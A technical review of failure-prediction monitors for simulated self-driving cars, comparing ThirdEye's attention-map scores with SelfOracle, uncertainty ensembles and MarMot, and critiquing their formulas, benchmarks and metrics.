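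Here n is the number of copies, and every pixel in every copy gets its own random change with standard deviation σ. Stocco and colleagues follow the original paper's suggestion of 20 copies and 20% noise. According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), the percentage is σ divided by the difference between the image's highest and lowest pixel values. σ is therefore 0.2 for an image with brightness from 0 to 1, and would be smaller for a washed-out image in fog.

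With enough copies, the averaged map is the derivative of the network's average output on noisy versions of the image. It therefore describes how the network responds to noisy images, but the network steers the car using the clean image.

The noise can also push pixels outside the valid range. With σ = 0.2, this happens to a mid-grey pixel in about 1% of copies, but to a pure black or white pixel in half of them. *AdaptGrad* (2024) estimates that these invalid values cause up to 12.6% of the noise remaining in SmoothGrad maps. Night and snow scenes probably have more pixels near the ends of the range, so their maps may be noisier even if the driving network handles these scenes well.

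Averaging 20 copies doesn't remove all the randomness, so two maps of the same image will differ slightly unless the software reuses the same noise. A score based on changes between maps could therefore stay above zero even if the car stood still. The threshold allows for some of this variation because the nominal drives contain it too.

### ThirdEye's three scores

ThirdEye can turn the maps into a score in three ways:

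- The heatmap average (HA) is the mean of all the values in the map.
- The heatmap derivative (HD) measures how much the map differs from the previous frame's. Stocco and colleagues reason that frequent changes may indicate a network with little confidence.
- The heatmap reconstruction loss (HRL) is the mean squared error of a variational autoencoder that rebuilds the map. The autoencoder learns from maps of normal driving and has a code of two numbers.

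For example, a map might have four pixels, two in the background and two on the lane edges. In normal driving, all the attention is on the lane edges, but in the next frame it is weaker and spread evenly over all four pixels. The toy autoencoder has learned that the background is always 0 and that both lane edges have the same value, so it encodes each map as the average of the two edge values.

| | Normal map | Next map |
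|---|---|---|
| Background, background, left edge, right edge | 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Average (HA) | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Mean signed change (HD as printed) | – | −0.1 |
| Mean absolute change | – | 0.4 |
| Map rebuilt by the autoencoder | 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8 | 0, 0, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Reconstruction error (HRL) | 0 | 0.045 |

The scores behave differently if the attention moves without getting weaker. If the second map were 0.8, 0.8, 0, 0, the average would still be 0.4, so HA would not detect the change. The mean absolute change would jump to 0.8 for one frame, then return to 0 if the attention stayed on the background. The reconstruction error would rise to 0.32 and stay there, so HRL is the best suited of the three to detecting attention that stays in the wrong place.

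### Problems with the published formulas

The paper defines HD without absolute values:

∇hₜ = (1/WHC) × Σ (hₜ[i][j][c] − hₜ₋₁[i][j][c])

where W, H and C are the map's width, height and number of channels. Increases at some pixels cancel decreases at others. In the table, every pixel changes by 0.3 or 0.5, yet the result is only −0.1. If the second map were 0.4 everywhere, the result would be exactly 0.

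The mean difference between two maps equals the difference between their means, so HD as printed is the change in HA from one frame to the next. Its mean over a window of frames would depend only on the window's last map and the map just before the window, however much the attention moved in between.

ThirdEye probably computed something else. Over a lap, the rises and falls in HA roughly balance, so many of the signed scores would be negative. But Stocco and colleagues fit a Gamma distribution to the scores because, they say, the scores are strictly positive. If the program drops the minus signs, the result depends on when it does so. In the example, taking the absolute value at each pixel gives 0.4, while taking it after averaging gives 0.1 because positive and negative changes still cancel.

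The other published descriptions don't settle the question. *ADS Testing with Attention* (Prazeres, 2023), a master's thesis by one of ThirdEye's developers, gives the same signed formula, as do the slides by Stocco and colleagues. The README for the released code, *ASE 2022*, names the script that calculates HA and HD but doesn't explain the calculation. Anyone who rebuilds the monitor should take the formula from that script instead of the paper.

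HA has problems too. The two-pixel network's values of +20 and −20 average to zero, so HA also needs absolute values to measure the strength of attention. Stocco and colleagues expect lower intensity before a failure, but ThirdEye raises an alarm only when a score is above its threshold, so HA's fall from 0.4 to 0.3 in the table would not trigger one.

Despite this, HA predicted most misbehaviours in the tests when ThirdEye used the maximum score in each window. Rescaling could explain why, though the paper doesn't mention it. Software that draws heat maps often divides each map by its largest value, so that the brightest pixel is always 1. The two maps in the table would become 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 1, with averages of 0.5 and 1. HA would then measure how widely the attention is spread. Rescaling would also hide the difference between a healthy network and one that steers half as hard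 as it should.

### Can scattered attention reveal a faulty network?

Stocco and colleagues illustrate their reasoning with two maps. In the map from normal driving, the high values form two clusters along the edges of the lane. In the map from unfamiliar conditions, a few seconds before the car leaves the road, much of the attention is on the background instead of the road. They interpret this as uncertainty in the network. They do not report how often attention scatters like this before a failure, or how often it does so when nothing goes wrong.

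Stocco and colleagues also describe a mutant that drives straight on at a right-hand bend in sunshine. ThirdEye's HD score rises above the threshold a few seconds before the car leaves the road, while SelfOracle's reconstruction error does so only when the car is already off the road. This supports the case for white-box monitors, though it is a single example that they selected.

ThirdEye's results for mutants are harder to interpret because its threshold was calibrated on sunny laps driven by the original DAVE-2. A mutant's maps may look abnormal simply because they come from a different network, even when no failure is near.

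Eight of the 18 mutants listed in the README have a different activation function, one of the non-linear functions that shape the derivative. This change can alter the maps even if the car drives just as well. One could check this by training several healthy networks from different random starting weights and running ThirdEye on them with the original threshold. If ThirdEye often raised alarms on these networks too, its high recall on mutants would come partly from detecting unfamiliar networks rather than approaching failures.

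Developers of a real car would also have no fault-free version of a faulty network to calibrate the monitor on. They would record nominal maps from the network they planned to use, and if it was badly trained, its scattered attention would count as normal. The monitor could then detect only moments when the maps differed from that network's usual ones. The spike before the missed bend may be such a moment, but the test doesn't show whether it would exceed a threshold set on the mutant's own laps.

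### Earlier monitors that used saliency maps

Stocco and colleagues describe ThirdEye as, to their knowledge, the first system to use explanation techniques to estimate a driving network's confidence and predict failures of the whole car. Two 2019 papers had already used saliency maps, another name for attention maps, to judge whether a steering network could be trusted.

In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang trained a second network to predict PilotNet's steering errors from its saliency maps. They had 54,000 images from a single front camera. They made the maps with a weakly trained PilotNet so that the second network would have enough errors to learn from. The second network had the same design as PilotNet and started from its convolutional layers. It would not train properly without this transfer, possibly because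 the maps hold less information than the camera images.

Mohseni and colleagues treated a steering error of more than five degrees as unsafe. For steering angles up to 30°, the second network detected 42% of unsafe errors from the attention maps and 18% from the camera images. Between 30° and 60°, it detected 56% from the maps and 51% from the images, and between 60° and 90° it detected 68% from either. The maps therefore helped mainly on gentle bends and straight roads. They don't report false alarms, so part of the maps' advantage may have come from the network predicting large errors more often.

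Chen, Yoon and Shao (2019), in *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning*, used a method closer to ThirdEye's. They computed attention maps from a steering network, trained an autoencoder on them, and treated poorly reconstructed maps as a sign of an unfamiliar scene. They argued that an autoencoder trained on camera images has to reproduce irrelevant details, such as the shape of clouds, while the maps keep mostly what matters for steering.

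HRL works in much the same way, but Chen and colleagues trained their autoencoder to maximise structural similarity instead of minimising squared error. Structural similarity compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches of two images, and is 1 for a perfect match. In one of their examples, adding noise to a picture produced nearly the same squared error as brightening it (91.7 and 90.6), but the structural similarity was 0.64 for the noisy version and 0.98 for the brighter one.

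Chen and colleagues trained the autoencoder on attention maps from real driving in Mountain View, California, and tested it on 500 other images from there and 500 from a model car on an indoor track. The average structural similarity was about 0.7 for the street images and almost 0 for the indoor ones. The monitor classed all the indoor images as unfamiliar, but this is an easy test because the two places look very different. When squared error was used instead, maps separated the two datasets better than camera images did, which is some evidence that the maps help. The researchers report no test of structural similarity on camera images, so it is unclear how much the maps contributed to their best result.

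A harder test used street images with added noise. Squared error on the maps could not separate noisy images from clean ones, but structural similarity could. ThirdEye's HRL uses squared error, so structural similarity is an obvious alternative to try.

ThirdEye's claim to be first holds only in a narrow sense. Mohseni and colleagues had already used saliency maps to estimate a steering network's reliability, but their method predicted errors on single images and needed known errors to learn from. Chen and colleagues had already combined such maps with an autoencoder, but they tried to detect unfamiliar scenes and explicitly did not assess whether the steering was correct. Unlike both, ThirdEye predicts when a car under the network's control will leave the road, and it learns only from normal driving.

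The ThirdEye paper does not make these differences clear. It describes the work by Mohseni and colleagues as predicting a steering angle, but their second network predicted the steering error, which is much closer to ThirdEye's purpose. It does not cite Chen, Yoon and Shao.

### Do the maps reflect what the network has learned?

A map can highlight the lane edges even if the network doesn't use them to steer. One test is to replace the network's weights with random numbers, or train it on random labels, and see whether the map changes. If it stays the same, it cannot depend on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo and colleagues (2018), is a well-known paper on such tests. According to *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025), such studies found that many saliency maps did not change. Its summary doesn't separate the results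 by method, so we can't tell from it whether SmoothGrad is affected.

Both 2019 papers used VisualBackProp, which combines the outputs of the convolutional layers. It ignores the fully connected layers that turn those outputs into a steering angle, so randomising their weights would leave the map unchanged even though the car could no longer steer. ThirdEye used SmoothGrad, whose derivative runs through every layer, so the same change would normally alter its maps.

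VisualBackProp can still reflect training in the convolutional layers. In a preliminary experiment, Chen and colleagues compared the maps of a network trained on real steering angles with those of a network trained on random ones. They took the difference as evidence that the maps depend on learned features such as road edges, but the published evidence is one image, which they judged by eye.

Even if an attention map changes with the network's weights, it may be a poor guide to what the network uses to steer. Lane edges are among the sharpest contrasts in a road image, and even filters with random weights can respond to contrast. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* cites evidence that Grad-CAM, another method for making such maps, sometimes highlights road edges that the driving network did not use. A map that highlights the lane edges is therefore weak evidence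 that the network uses them to steer.

Different types of explanation technique can also give dissimilar explanations for the same inputs, according to a comparison by Zohdinasab and colleagues cited in *XMutant* (2025). ThirdEye has been tested only with SmoothGrad, and Stocco and colleagues acknowledge that another explanation method might change its effectiveness.

A more direct test is to hide the pixels that the map ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (2024) did this for transformers that predict driving actions such as "move forward", masking up to the top 20% of pixels. Many researchers display a transformer's raw attention weights as heat maps. These maps did worst on both measures of how well they identified the important pixels. They were also badly scattered, highlighting flower beds and a distant traffic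 sign.

These results don't carry over directly to ThirdEye, because DAVE-2 has no attention layers and SmoothGrad uses derivatives. But they show that a scattered map can result from the method used to make it, even if the network is confident. The same masking test would be easy to run on DAVE-2 by hiding the 20% of pixels with the highest attention scores in each sunny image, measuring the change in steering angle and comparing it with the change from hiding a random 20%.

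A monitor can be useful even if its attention maps misrepresent the network's reasons, as long as its score reliably rises before crashes and seldom at other times. But the case for expecting ThirdEye to work on new roads depends on the maps showing the network losing track of the lane. If they don't, ThirdEye's detection rates are evidence only for networks and conditions like those in the tests.

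More recent driving research often uses attention to explain predictions rather than to predict failures. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), a systematic review, found that most methods for explaining planning and prediction relied on attention weights. It calls such explanations unreliable and recommends considering methods that don't use attention weights.

*Beyond the Beep* (2026) describes BADAS-2.0, a system that predicts collisions from driving video and shows heat maps alongside its alerts. It builds the heat maps from the transformer's attention weights in several late layers and gives each frame about 1.6 times the weight of the one before. The heat maps don't affect whether the system raises an alert.

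In the published examples, attention was most concentrated in two small versions of BADAS-2.0 and most diffuse in its predecessor, BADAS-1.0. *Beyond the Beep* attributes diffuse attention in one of its large models partly to training that started from general video instead of driving footage. The spread of attention can therefore depend on a network's size and training history as well as on the current danger, so a threshold set for one network may not suit another.

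*XMutant* uses explanations to generate test inputs for neural networks. In its tests of a whole simulated car, it uses ThirdEye's HD score to measure how unsafe the driving is. This shows that other researchers find the score useful, but *XMutant* does not independently test whether the score predicts crashes.

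## Comparing the monitors on the same recorded failures

Two studies ran SelfOracle and ThirdEye on the same recorded drives and ranked them in opposite orders. In 2022, ThirdEye's average F3 score was 85 out of 100 and SelfOracle's was 57. In a 2024 re-test, SelfOracle scored 75 and ThirdEye 66. A third kind of monitor, which measures how much 50 driving networks disagree about the steering angle, scored 94.

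### The three-part benchmark

Stocco and colleagues assembled the benchmark for the ThirdEye study from 71 one-lap drives in the Udacity simulator:

- **Extreme weather:** 21 drives from the SelfOracle study, in which DAVE-2 met rain, snow, fog, a day/night cycle or a combination of these.
- **Moderate weather:** 30 new drives with rain, fog or snow, each at ten strengths from 10% to 100%. The simulator's dark, bad-weather sky was switched off.
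- **Mutants:** 20 drives in sunshine by faulty versions of DAVE-2.

The mutants came from DeepCrime, a tool that introduces the kinds of faults developers make in practice. Stocco and colleagues ran all its DAVE-2 mutants and discarded those that drove badly from the start. The README in *ASE 2022* lists 18. Eight have a changed activation function, four a changed dropout rate, three added weight regularisation and one a different loss function. Only two were trained on wrong labels. One of the eight activation changes switches to ReLU, which the paper lists as DAVE-2's usual activation function, so the mutants may derive from a slightly different network than the one used in the weather tests.

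The drives contain 349 failures. Mutants caused 66% of them, or about 230 in 20 laps. That is 11 to 12 failures a lap, compared with two or three a lap in bad weather. Failures by the same network on the same lap are hardly independent, so the benchmark is in effect a sample of 21 networks, 20 faulty and one healthy.

For each failure, Stocco and colleagues checked whether the monitor raised an alarm in a 15-frame window one, two or three seconds earlier. They intended each window to cover one second of driving.

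### ThirdEye's results in 2022

The table gives precision, recall and F3 as percentages, averaged over the three warning times. All the monitors use the maximum score in each window and ε = 0.05. ThirdEye scores an attention map by its average (HA), its change since the previous frame (HD) or its reconstruction error (HRL).

| | HA | HD | HRL | SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | 39 / 90 / 81 | 30 / 100 / 80 | 27 / 89 / 79 | 23 / 87 / 33 |
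| Moderate weather | 44 / 78 / 72 | 34 / 96 / 80 | 34 / 98 / 82 | 23 / 98 / 69 |
| Mutants | 82 / 100 / 98 | 69 / 100 / 96 | 69 / 100 / 96 | 48 / 74 / 69 |
| Average | 55 / 89 / 83 | 44 / 99 / 85 | 44 / 96 / 85 | 31 / 86 / 57 |

The paper's headline figure, that ThirdEye predicts 98% of misbehaviours, is HD's average recall three seconds ahead. HD and SelfOracle differed most on the mutants. SelfOracle predicted 97% of the mutants' failures one second ahead, 70% two seconds ahead and 54% three seconds ahead, while HD predicted at least 99% at each of these times.

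SelfOracle's F3 of 33 in extreme weather is almost certainly a mistake, because its precision of 23% and recall of 87% give an F3 of about 68. Averaging over separate drives could lower the figure somewhat, but the same three scores (33, 32 and 33 for the three warning times) also appear in SelfOracle's results for mean windowing, where the precision and recall are different. Replacing 33 with 68 raises SelfOracle's overall average from 57 to 69 and reduces ThirdEye's lead from 28 points to 16.

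Taking the maximum helped every monitor. With the mean, which SelfOracle originally used, HD's average F3 was 61 instead of 85, and SelfOracle caught only 9% of the mutants' failures two seconds ahead and 3% three seconds ahead. Stocco and colleagues used the maximum for SelfOracle too, which made it a much stronger baseline than the published version.

### What a high F3 score can hide

F3 penalizes false alarms very little. At 100% recall, F3 = 10P/(9P + 1), where P is the precision.

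| Precision, with recall at 100% | F3 | False alarms per correct alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53 | 9 |
| 20% | 71 | 4 |
| 30% | 81 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 91 | 1 |
| 70% | 96 | 0.4 |

The 30% row shows HD in extreme weather. It missed no failures, but seven in ten of its alarms were false. A monitor that raised no false alarms but missed 21% of the failures would also score 81, though drivers would probably find the two very different to use.

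The score of a monitor that always sounds an alarm would show how much of an F3 of 85 is possible without distinguishing failures from normal driving. Calculating it requires the number of normal windows, which neither study reports. In the re-test, two sunny laps produced 11,031 images, so a lap has roughly 370 windows of 15 frames. If the studies scored each drive separately against one sunny lap, a constant alarm would have an average F3 of about 12. If they pooled all the failures in each part of the benchmark and scored them against a single lap, it would have an F3 of about 70, slightly above SelfOracle's corrected 69.

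The lower figure is more consistent with the published numbers. In the re-test, an ensemble of five networks has a precision of 100% in moderate weather one and two seconds before a failure, but 72% three seconds before. New false alarms are unlikely to explain the drop, because the sunny lap and the threshold are the same each time. The drop would make sense if the program calculated precision for each drive, gave a drive with no correct alarms a precision of zero, and averaged the results. A constant alarm would then score poorly on this measure.

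Precision depends heavily on how often the car fails. HD's precision is 69% on the mutants and about 32% in bad weather, even though it raises about five false alarms per drive in both cases. Its precision is higher on the mutants because they failed more often.

### Where the false alarms came from

Both studies count false alarms only on sunny laps driven by the healthy network. They mention only three such laps, one for each part of the benchmark, which they recorded to set the thresholds. Unless the papers leave out others, both studies counted false alarms on the same laps they used to set the thresholds.

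This makes the precision figures rather weak evidence. At ε = 0.05, about 5% of the windows on those laps should exceed the threshold by design, so differences in precision between monitors at the same ε would mostly reflect how well the Gamma curve fits their scores. A fresh sunny lap would have been a better test and would have taken little effort to record.

A bigger problem is that the newer benchmark never counts alarms in harmless bad weather as false. The 2020 tests did, and those alarms were the main reason SelfOracle's precision was only 28%. In the newer benchmark, a monitor that raised an alarm whenever conditions were not sunny would score 100% for precision, recall and F3 on both weather sets. The re-test therefore did not measure the "low or zero false alarm rate in anomalous conditions" claimed in its conclusion.

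The evaluation on mutants has the same problem. An alarm raised while a mutant is driving well, half a lap before it fails, does not lower the monitor's score, so a monitor that always treated every mutant as abnormal would get a perfect score. ThirdEye's recall on the mutants hardly changes between one and three seconds before a failure, which is what such a monitor would produce. Stocco and colleagues similarly suggest that recall is stable because mutants always have a fairly high level of internal uncertainty. Detecting this uncertainty may be useful for rejecting a bad network before anyone drives with it, but it does not predict when the car will leave the road.

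### Measuring uncertainty by disagreement

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco report the re-test in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*. They added two monitors that estimate how uncertain the steering is.

A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Each one ends up with a somewhat different solution, or a different local optimum, as *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) puts it. Training pushes all of them towards the human driver's angle on familiar images. On unfamiliar ones nothing keeps them together, so their answers tend to spread out. For N networks with outputs f₁(x), …, f_N(x) and mean μ, the score is the variance

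σ² = (1/N) × Σ (fₙ(x) − μ)²

Suppose five networks are given an image of a familiar bend and output steering angles of 4.8°, 4.9°, 5.0°, 5.1° and 5.2°. In snow, they output −3°, 1°, 5°, 9° and 13°. The mean is 5° both times, but the variance rises from 0.02 to 32.

Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread from one network by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off. Grewal and colleagues put dropout layers between all the layers of DAVE-2 and retrained it at dropout rates from 5% to 35%. At rates above 40%, the network could not complete a lap. They tried between 2 and 128 runs per image. These partial networks share most of their weights, so they may well make the same mistakes more often than separately trained networks.

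### The 2024 re-test

Grewal and colleagues used the same three sets of drives, but with 265 failures instead of 349, and don't explain the difference. They tested ThirdEye with HD and SelfOracle with its variational autoencoder, and took the maximum in each window as before. The cells again give precision, recall and F3.

| | 5 networks | 50 networks | Dropout, 32 passes | SelfOracle | ThirdEye |
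|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target false-alarm rate ε | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Extreme weather | 42 / 100 / 87 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 22 / 96 / 71 | 72 / 95 / 92 | 19 / 94 / 66 |
| Moderate weather | 91 / 89 / 89 | 91 / 90 / 90 | 26 / 83 / 67 | 44 / 84 / 76 | 12 / 75 / 47 |
| Mutants | 100 / 92 / 93 | 98 / 93 / 93 | 63 / 95 / 90 | 65 / 57 / 57 | 43 / 95 / 84 |
| Average | 78 / 94 / 90 | 96 / 94 / 94 | 37 / 92 / 76 | 60 / 79 / 75 | 24 / 88 / 66 |

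The ensemble of 50 has higher precision and recall than SelfOracle on all three sets. ThirdEye beats it only in recall on the mutants, by two percentage points, and ThirdEye's precision there is 43%, compared with 98% for the ensemble. The ensemble's win therefore doesn't depend on the choice of F3.

Its near-perfect precision is to be expected at ε = 0.001, since a lap of a few hundred windows should then contain less than one false alarm, particularly if that lap was also used to set the threshold. The recall is more informative. Even with such a strict threshold, the monitor caught 94% of the failures, so the networks usually disagreed much more before a failure than at any point on the sunny laps. For the weather drives, though, this may only mean that the networks disagree more in rain than in sunshine.

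Dropout did no better than SelfOracle overall, and the small difference between them was not statistically significant. Dropout's average F3 was 76 with 32 passes, 73 with 64 and 74 with 128. More passes make the variance estimate less noisy but did not raise the score, so noise probably did not limit dropout's performance.

The ensemble of 50 also scored lower on earlier warnings. Its F3, averaged over the three sets, was 100 one second before a failure, 99 at two seconds and 84 at three. SelfOracle's fell further, from 89 to 75 to 61, so the ensemble led by 11 points at one second, 24 at two and 23 at three.

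Grewal and colleagues gave each monitor the ε that scored best on the evaluation drives. A developer has to choose ε before seeing any crashes, so these are best-case scores. The uncertainty monitors also had more chances to score well, because the comparison included 63 dropout configurations and 30 ensembles but only one configuration each of SelfOracle and ThirdEye. Picking the best results probably inflated the ensembles' scores only a little, because they did well at every ε from 0.05 to 0.00001. ThirdEye did best at 0.05, the loosest setting tested, so it might have done even better at a looser one.

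### Why SelfOracle overtook ThirdEye

The reversal happened on the weather drives. On the mutants, ThirdEye remained well ahead, with an F3 of 84 against 57.

A plausible explanation for SelfOracle's apparent improvement is its stricter setting, with ε lowered from 0.05 in 2022 to 0.01 in 2024. In 2022, its precision of 31% and recall of 86% meant about 191 false alarms for every 86 correct ones. If false alarms also fell to a fifth and recall stayed the same, precision would rise to about 69%. In the re-test, precision was 60% and recall was 79%, roughly as expected from a higher threshold. The mistaken 33 in the earlier table also accounts for part of the apparent improvement.

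ThirdEye's fall is harder to explain because its ε didn't change. Grewal and colleagues attribute the new scores to window length, which they matched to each drive's frame rate instead of fixing it at 15 frames.

The extreme-weather drives came from the SelfOracle study, so they presumably have its 10 to 13 frames a second. At that rate, fifteen frames last 1.2 to 1.5 seconds. Shortening the window to one second would then produce 15% to 50% more windows per lap and, at the same ε, proportionally more false alarms. ThirdEye's false alarms per correct alarm rose by more than that, from 2.3 to 4.3.

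The change in moderate weather was even larger, from about two false alarms per correct one to more than seven. One passage in the paper describes matching the windows to the frame rate on all three sets, but another describes doing so only on extreme weather. If the second description is right, the windows cannot explain ThirdEye's drop from 80 to 47 in moderate weather. The 84 missing failures may have contributed, since fewer failures mean lower precision for the same number of false alarms, but the published information isn't enough to determine the cause.

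The overall ranking also depends on how the three sets are combined. Both studies weight them equally, although mutants caused about two thirds of the failures in 2022. Weighting the re-test's scores by the 2022 shares puts ThirdEye ahead again, with about 75 to SelfOracle's roughly 66. An overall ranking is therefore not very useful. On these recordings, SelfOracle was better for bad weather in 2024, and ThirdEye was better for faulty networks in both studies.

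### Did the ensemble monitor the mutants at all?

In the 2022 study, ThirdEye computed its attention maps from the mutants themselves. Grewal and colleagues scored the 380,717 images in the existing recordings with an ensemble of networks that they had newly trained on sunny driving, keeping only networks that could drive several laps without failing. Their description implies that these healthy networks scored the images recorded while a mutant was driving, without using the mutant itself, so the ensemble's results on the mutants have a different meaning from ThirdEye's.

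The paper calls the ensemble a white-box monitor, but on the mutants it worked as a black-box one, because it measured its own uncertainty and used none of the mutant's internals. It could detect a coming failure only from the images, presumably when they showed the car already drifting into positions where healthy networks predict different steering corrections. The ensemble of 50 predicted 100% of the mutants' failures one second ahead, 97% two seconds ahead and 81% three seconds ahead, which is consistent with signs of trouble that grew as the car drifted.

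SelfOracle also read only the images, and it predicted 82%, 49% and 41% of the same failures. The images therefore contained much more information about the coming failures than its autoencoder extracted. This weakens the argument that a monitor needs access to a network's internals to detect that it is faulty.

This comparison doesn't show that an ensemble would protect a developer from a training mistake. If the labels are wrong, every network trained on them is likely to share the fault, so the networks could agree and still be wrong. A developer who had 50 correctly trained networks would also do better to let one of them drive. A proper test would be to train a whole ensemble with each of DeepCrime's faults, let it drive, and measure whether its members disagree before it fails.

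### Running costs

Grewal and colleagues timed the monitors on a desktop computer's processor, without using its graphics card.

| Monitor | Time per image |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 17.7 ms |
| SelfOracle | 12.8 ms |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 13.6 ms |
| Dropout, 128 passes | 46.9 ms |

The paper reports that ThirdEye takes 105 times as long as the ensembles, but it doesn't specify the ensemble's size. If the comparison is with an ensemble of five networks, ThirdEye takes about 260 ms per image. A new image arrives every 77 to 100 ms, so ThirdEye would have to skip at least two images in three. All the other monitors in the table could keep up.

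ThirdEye is bound to be slower, since it runs 20 noisy copies of each image through the network and calculates a derivative for each. If a derivative takes twice as long as an ordinary pass, this should take about as long as 60 passes, or around 25 ms based on the dropout timings. Much of the delay may therefore come from how the program is written, and a faster version seems possible.

In the ThirdEye paper, Stocco and colleagues argued against uncertainty measures partly because they might be too slow to use while driving. The re-test found the opposite for a network as small as DAVE-2, which takes up 4.7 MB. The ensemble of 50 used 1.37 GB of memory, compared with 7.3 GB for ThirdEye and 27.6 GB for SelfOracle. An autoencoder with a two-number code can hardly need 27.6 GB, so that figure too probably reflects the test program. Most of the extra work for the ensemble comes earlier, when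 developers have to train every network in it.

### Comparisons since 2024

Stocco and Tonella co-wrote both studies, and no independent group appears to have repeated the comparison on these recordings. Related work from 2025 and 2026 uses different driving systems and definitions of failure.

Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, retrained SelfOracle for the CARLA simulator and compared it with Foresee, their method for finding near misses worth testing further. Foresee exposed 38% more failures than SelfOracle and was 1.42 times as fast. The task was to find failures during testing, so the result is weak evidence of how many alarms would come in time on the road.

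Uncertainty looks less reliable on a more complex driving network. *Centaur* (2025) tested how well several uncertainty measures flag the scenes in which Hydra-MDP, a network that plans the car's path, would get a driving score of zero. The best measure caught 62.8% of these scenes. Ensembles also require more computation as networks grow. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses dropout and ensembles as baselines for collision warnings, but limited computing resources restricted the ensembles to two of the planners.

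Cheng and colleagues compare EvoEye, their monitor for the Apollo driving system, with its rivals at the same target false-positive rate of 5%. EvoEye's recall was higher than the best rival's by 37.8 percentage points on motorways and 29.8 points in cities. Comparing recall at a shared false-positive rate avoids both the weights in F3 and the separate choice of ε for each monitor. The most direct way to settle whether SelfOracle or ThirdEye is better would be to run the same comparison on the 71 Udacity drives, counting false positives on fresh sunny laps and in harmless rain.

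## How far the results reach beyond the Udacity tracks

*MarMot* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) reports that SelfOracle's variational autoencoder raised an alarm before all 65 weather failures in one test on Udacity recordings. On a small robot in a laboratory, it raised an alarm before only about one in ten failures caused by outside disturbances. Few other studies have run an image or attention monitor outside the Udacity simulator, and most of those did not measure whether alarms came in time.

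### What the Udacity tests hold fixed

The Udacity studies train the autoencoder on normal driving and test it on the same closed tracks, which probably makes both its recall and its false-alarm rate look better than they would be on new roads. Because the training images cover every bend, its errors in sunshine are low and steady, and snow or darkness stands out. Its errors would probably be higher on a new sunny road. Developers would then get more false alarms if they kept the old threshold, or miss more failures if they raised it.

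The simulated weather also makes detection easier. Udacity draws rain, snow and fog as particles over the whole image, which suits a score averaged over every pixel. *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (2019) describes a variational autoencoder trained on 8,413 images of sunny motorway driving. The autoencoder's scores separated the test images more clearly from copies with added fog than from pictures of city streets. Recall would probably be lower for glare, a wet lens or debris than for simulated fog.

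The simulated cars drove at about 30 mph, the speed at which Hussain and colleagues also recorded their training drives. This gives a monitor more time to detect drift than it would have at higher speeds. A car pointing 2.5° off course drifts 1.5 metres in 2.6 seconds at 30 mph, but in 1.1 seconds at 70 mph. The difference matters most for failures that show in the images only once the car is out of position, such as those of mutants. A monitor that reacts to heavy snow gives as much warning at either speed, because the snow is visible long before the crash.

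The tracks have no other vehicles, and adding traffic would probably lower both recall and precision. An autoencoder trained on empty roads would reconstruct a lorry badly and might raise a false alarm whenever one appeared. Training it on traffic would prevent some of these alarms, but the errors on normal images would then vary more, so the threshold would have to be higher. Some collisions also begin with an ordinary-looking image, such as one of a car ahead that is about to brake.

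The driving networks only steer, so they can't slow down when the road is hard to see. This makes failures in bad weather more frequent and raises the share of alarms that are correct. Naziri and Stocco tested two networks that also control speed, and both drove more slowly in heavy simulated weather. With such networks, a monitor that raised an alarm in the same weather would be wrong more often.

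Finally, the monitors score recorded frames, so an alarm never changes the drive. Because the simulator restarts the car after each crash, one snowy stretch can produce several failures for the monitor to predict. If the first alarm had stopped the car, the later failures would not have happened. Recordings also can't show whether a countermeasure would work in time. Some newer systems do intervene, such as Argus, a 2025 system that monitors the planned path and steps in when it detects a hazard (cited in Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026, *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*).

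Most of these choices make the published rates better than they would be on a public road, though nobody has measured by how much. The rover test changed several of these choices at once.

### Checking the steering against a mirrored image

Ayerdi and colleagues built their own monitor, MarMot, which needs no autoencoder. It alters the camera image in a way that should have a known effect on the steering, runs the driving network again and compares the two angles. If it mirrors the image left to right, the new angle should be equal and opposite to the old one, so the score is

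u = |−s − s′|

where s is the steering angle for the original image and s′ the angle for the mirrored one. A network that steers 6° for a bend and −2° for its mirror image gets a score of 4°. Four other versions of MarMot darken the image, change its colours, add noise or blur it slightly, and expect almost the same angle as before.

Mirroring can reveal a constant steering error, which ThirdEye's attention maps cannot. If a faulty network adds 5° to every angle, the score is 10°, because the added 5° does not change sign when the image is mirrored. But a network that halves every angle passes the mirror check, since its two angles are still equal and opposite. The check also requires driving to be symmetrical. Ayerdi and colleagues point out that it would not suit overtaking, and it would probably need changes for any road where traffic keeps to one side.

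The robot was a LeoRover, a four-wheeled vehicle that followed a track marked with coloured tape at up to 0.4 metres a second. Ayerdi and colleagues trained its driving network and the autoencoders on 13,325 images from two circuits and tested them on two others. They caused departures from the track in three ways:

- They applied 13 kinds of image filter, including noise, blur and artificial fog.
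- They changed the surroundings, for example by covering a lane line, shining a torch or placing an obstacle.
- They let mutants drive, which they had trained with a bad learning rate, noisy images or wrong labels.

They also ran the monitors on Udacity recordings from the ThirdEye benchmark, which contain 65 failures in bad weather or darkness and 180 failures by mutants. They did not include ThirdEye itself in the comparison.

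Ayerdi and colleagues did not use the Gamma distribution because some monitors' scores did not fit any standard distribution. Instead, they set each threshold 10% above the highest score from normal laps. For the robot, these were seven laps of the first test circuit. An alarm counted as correct if it came at any time before the departure.

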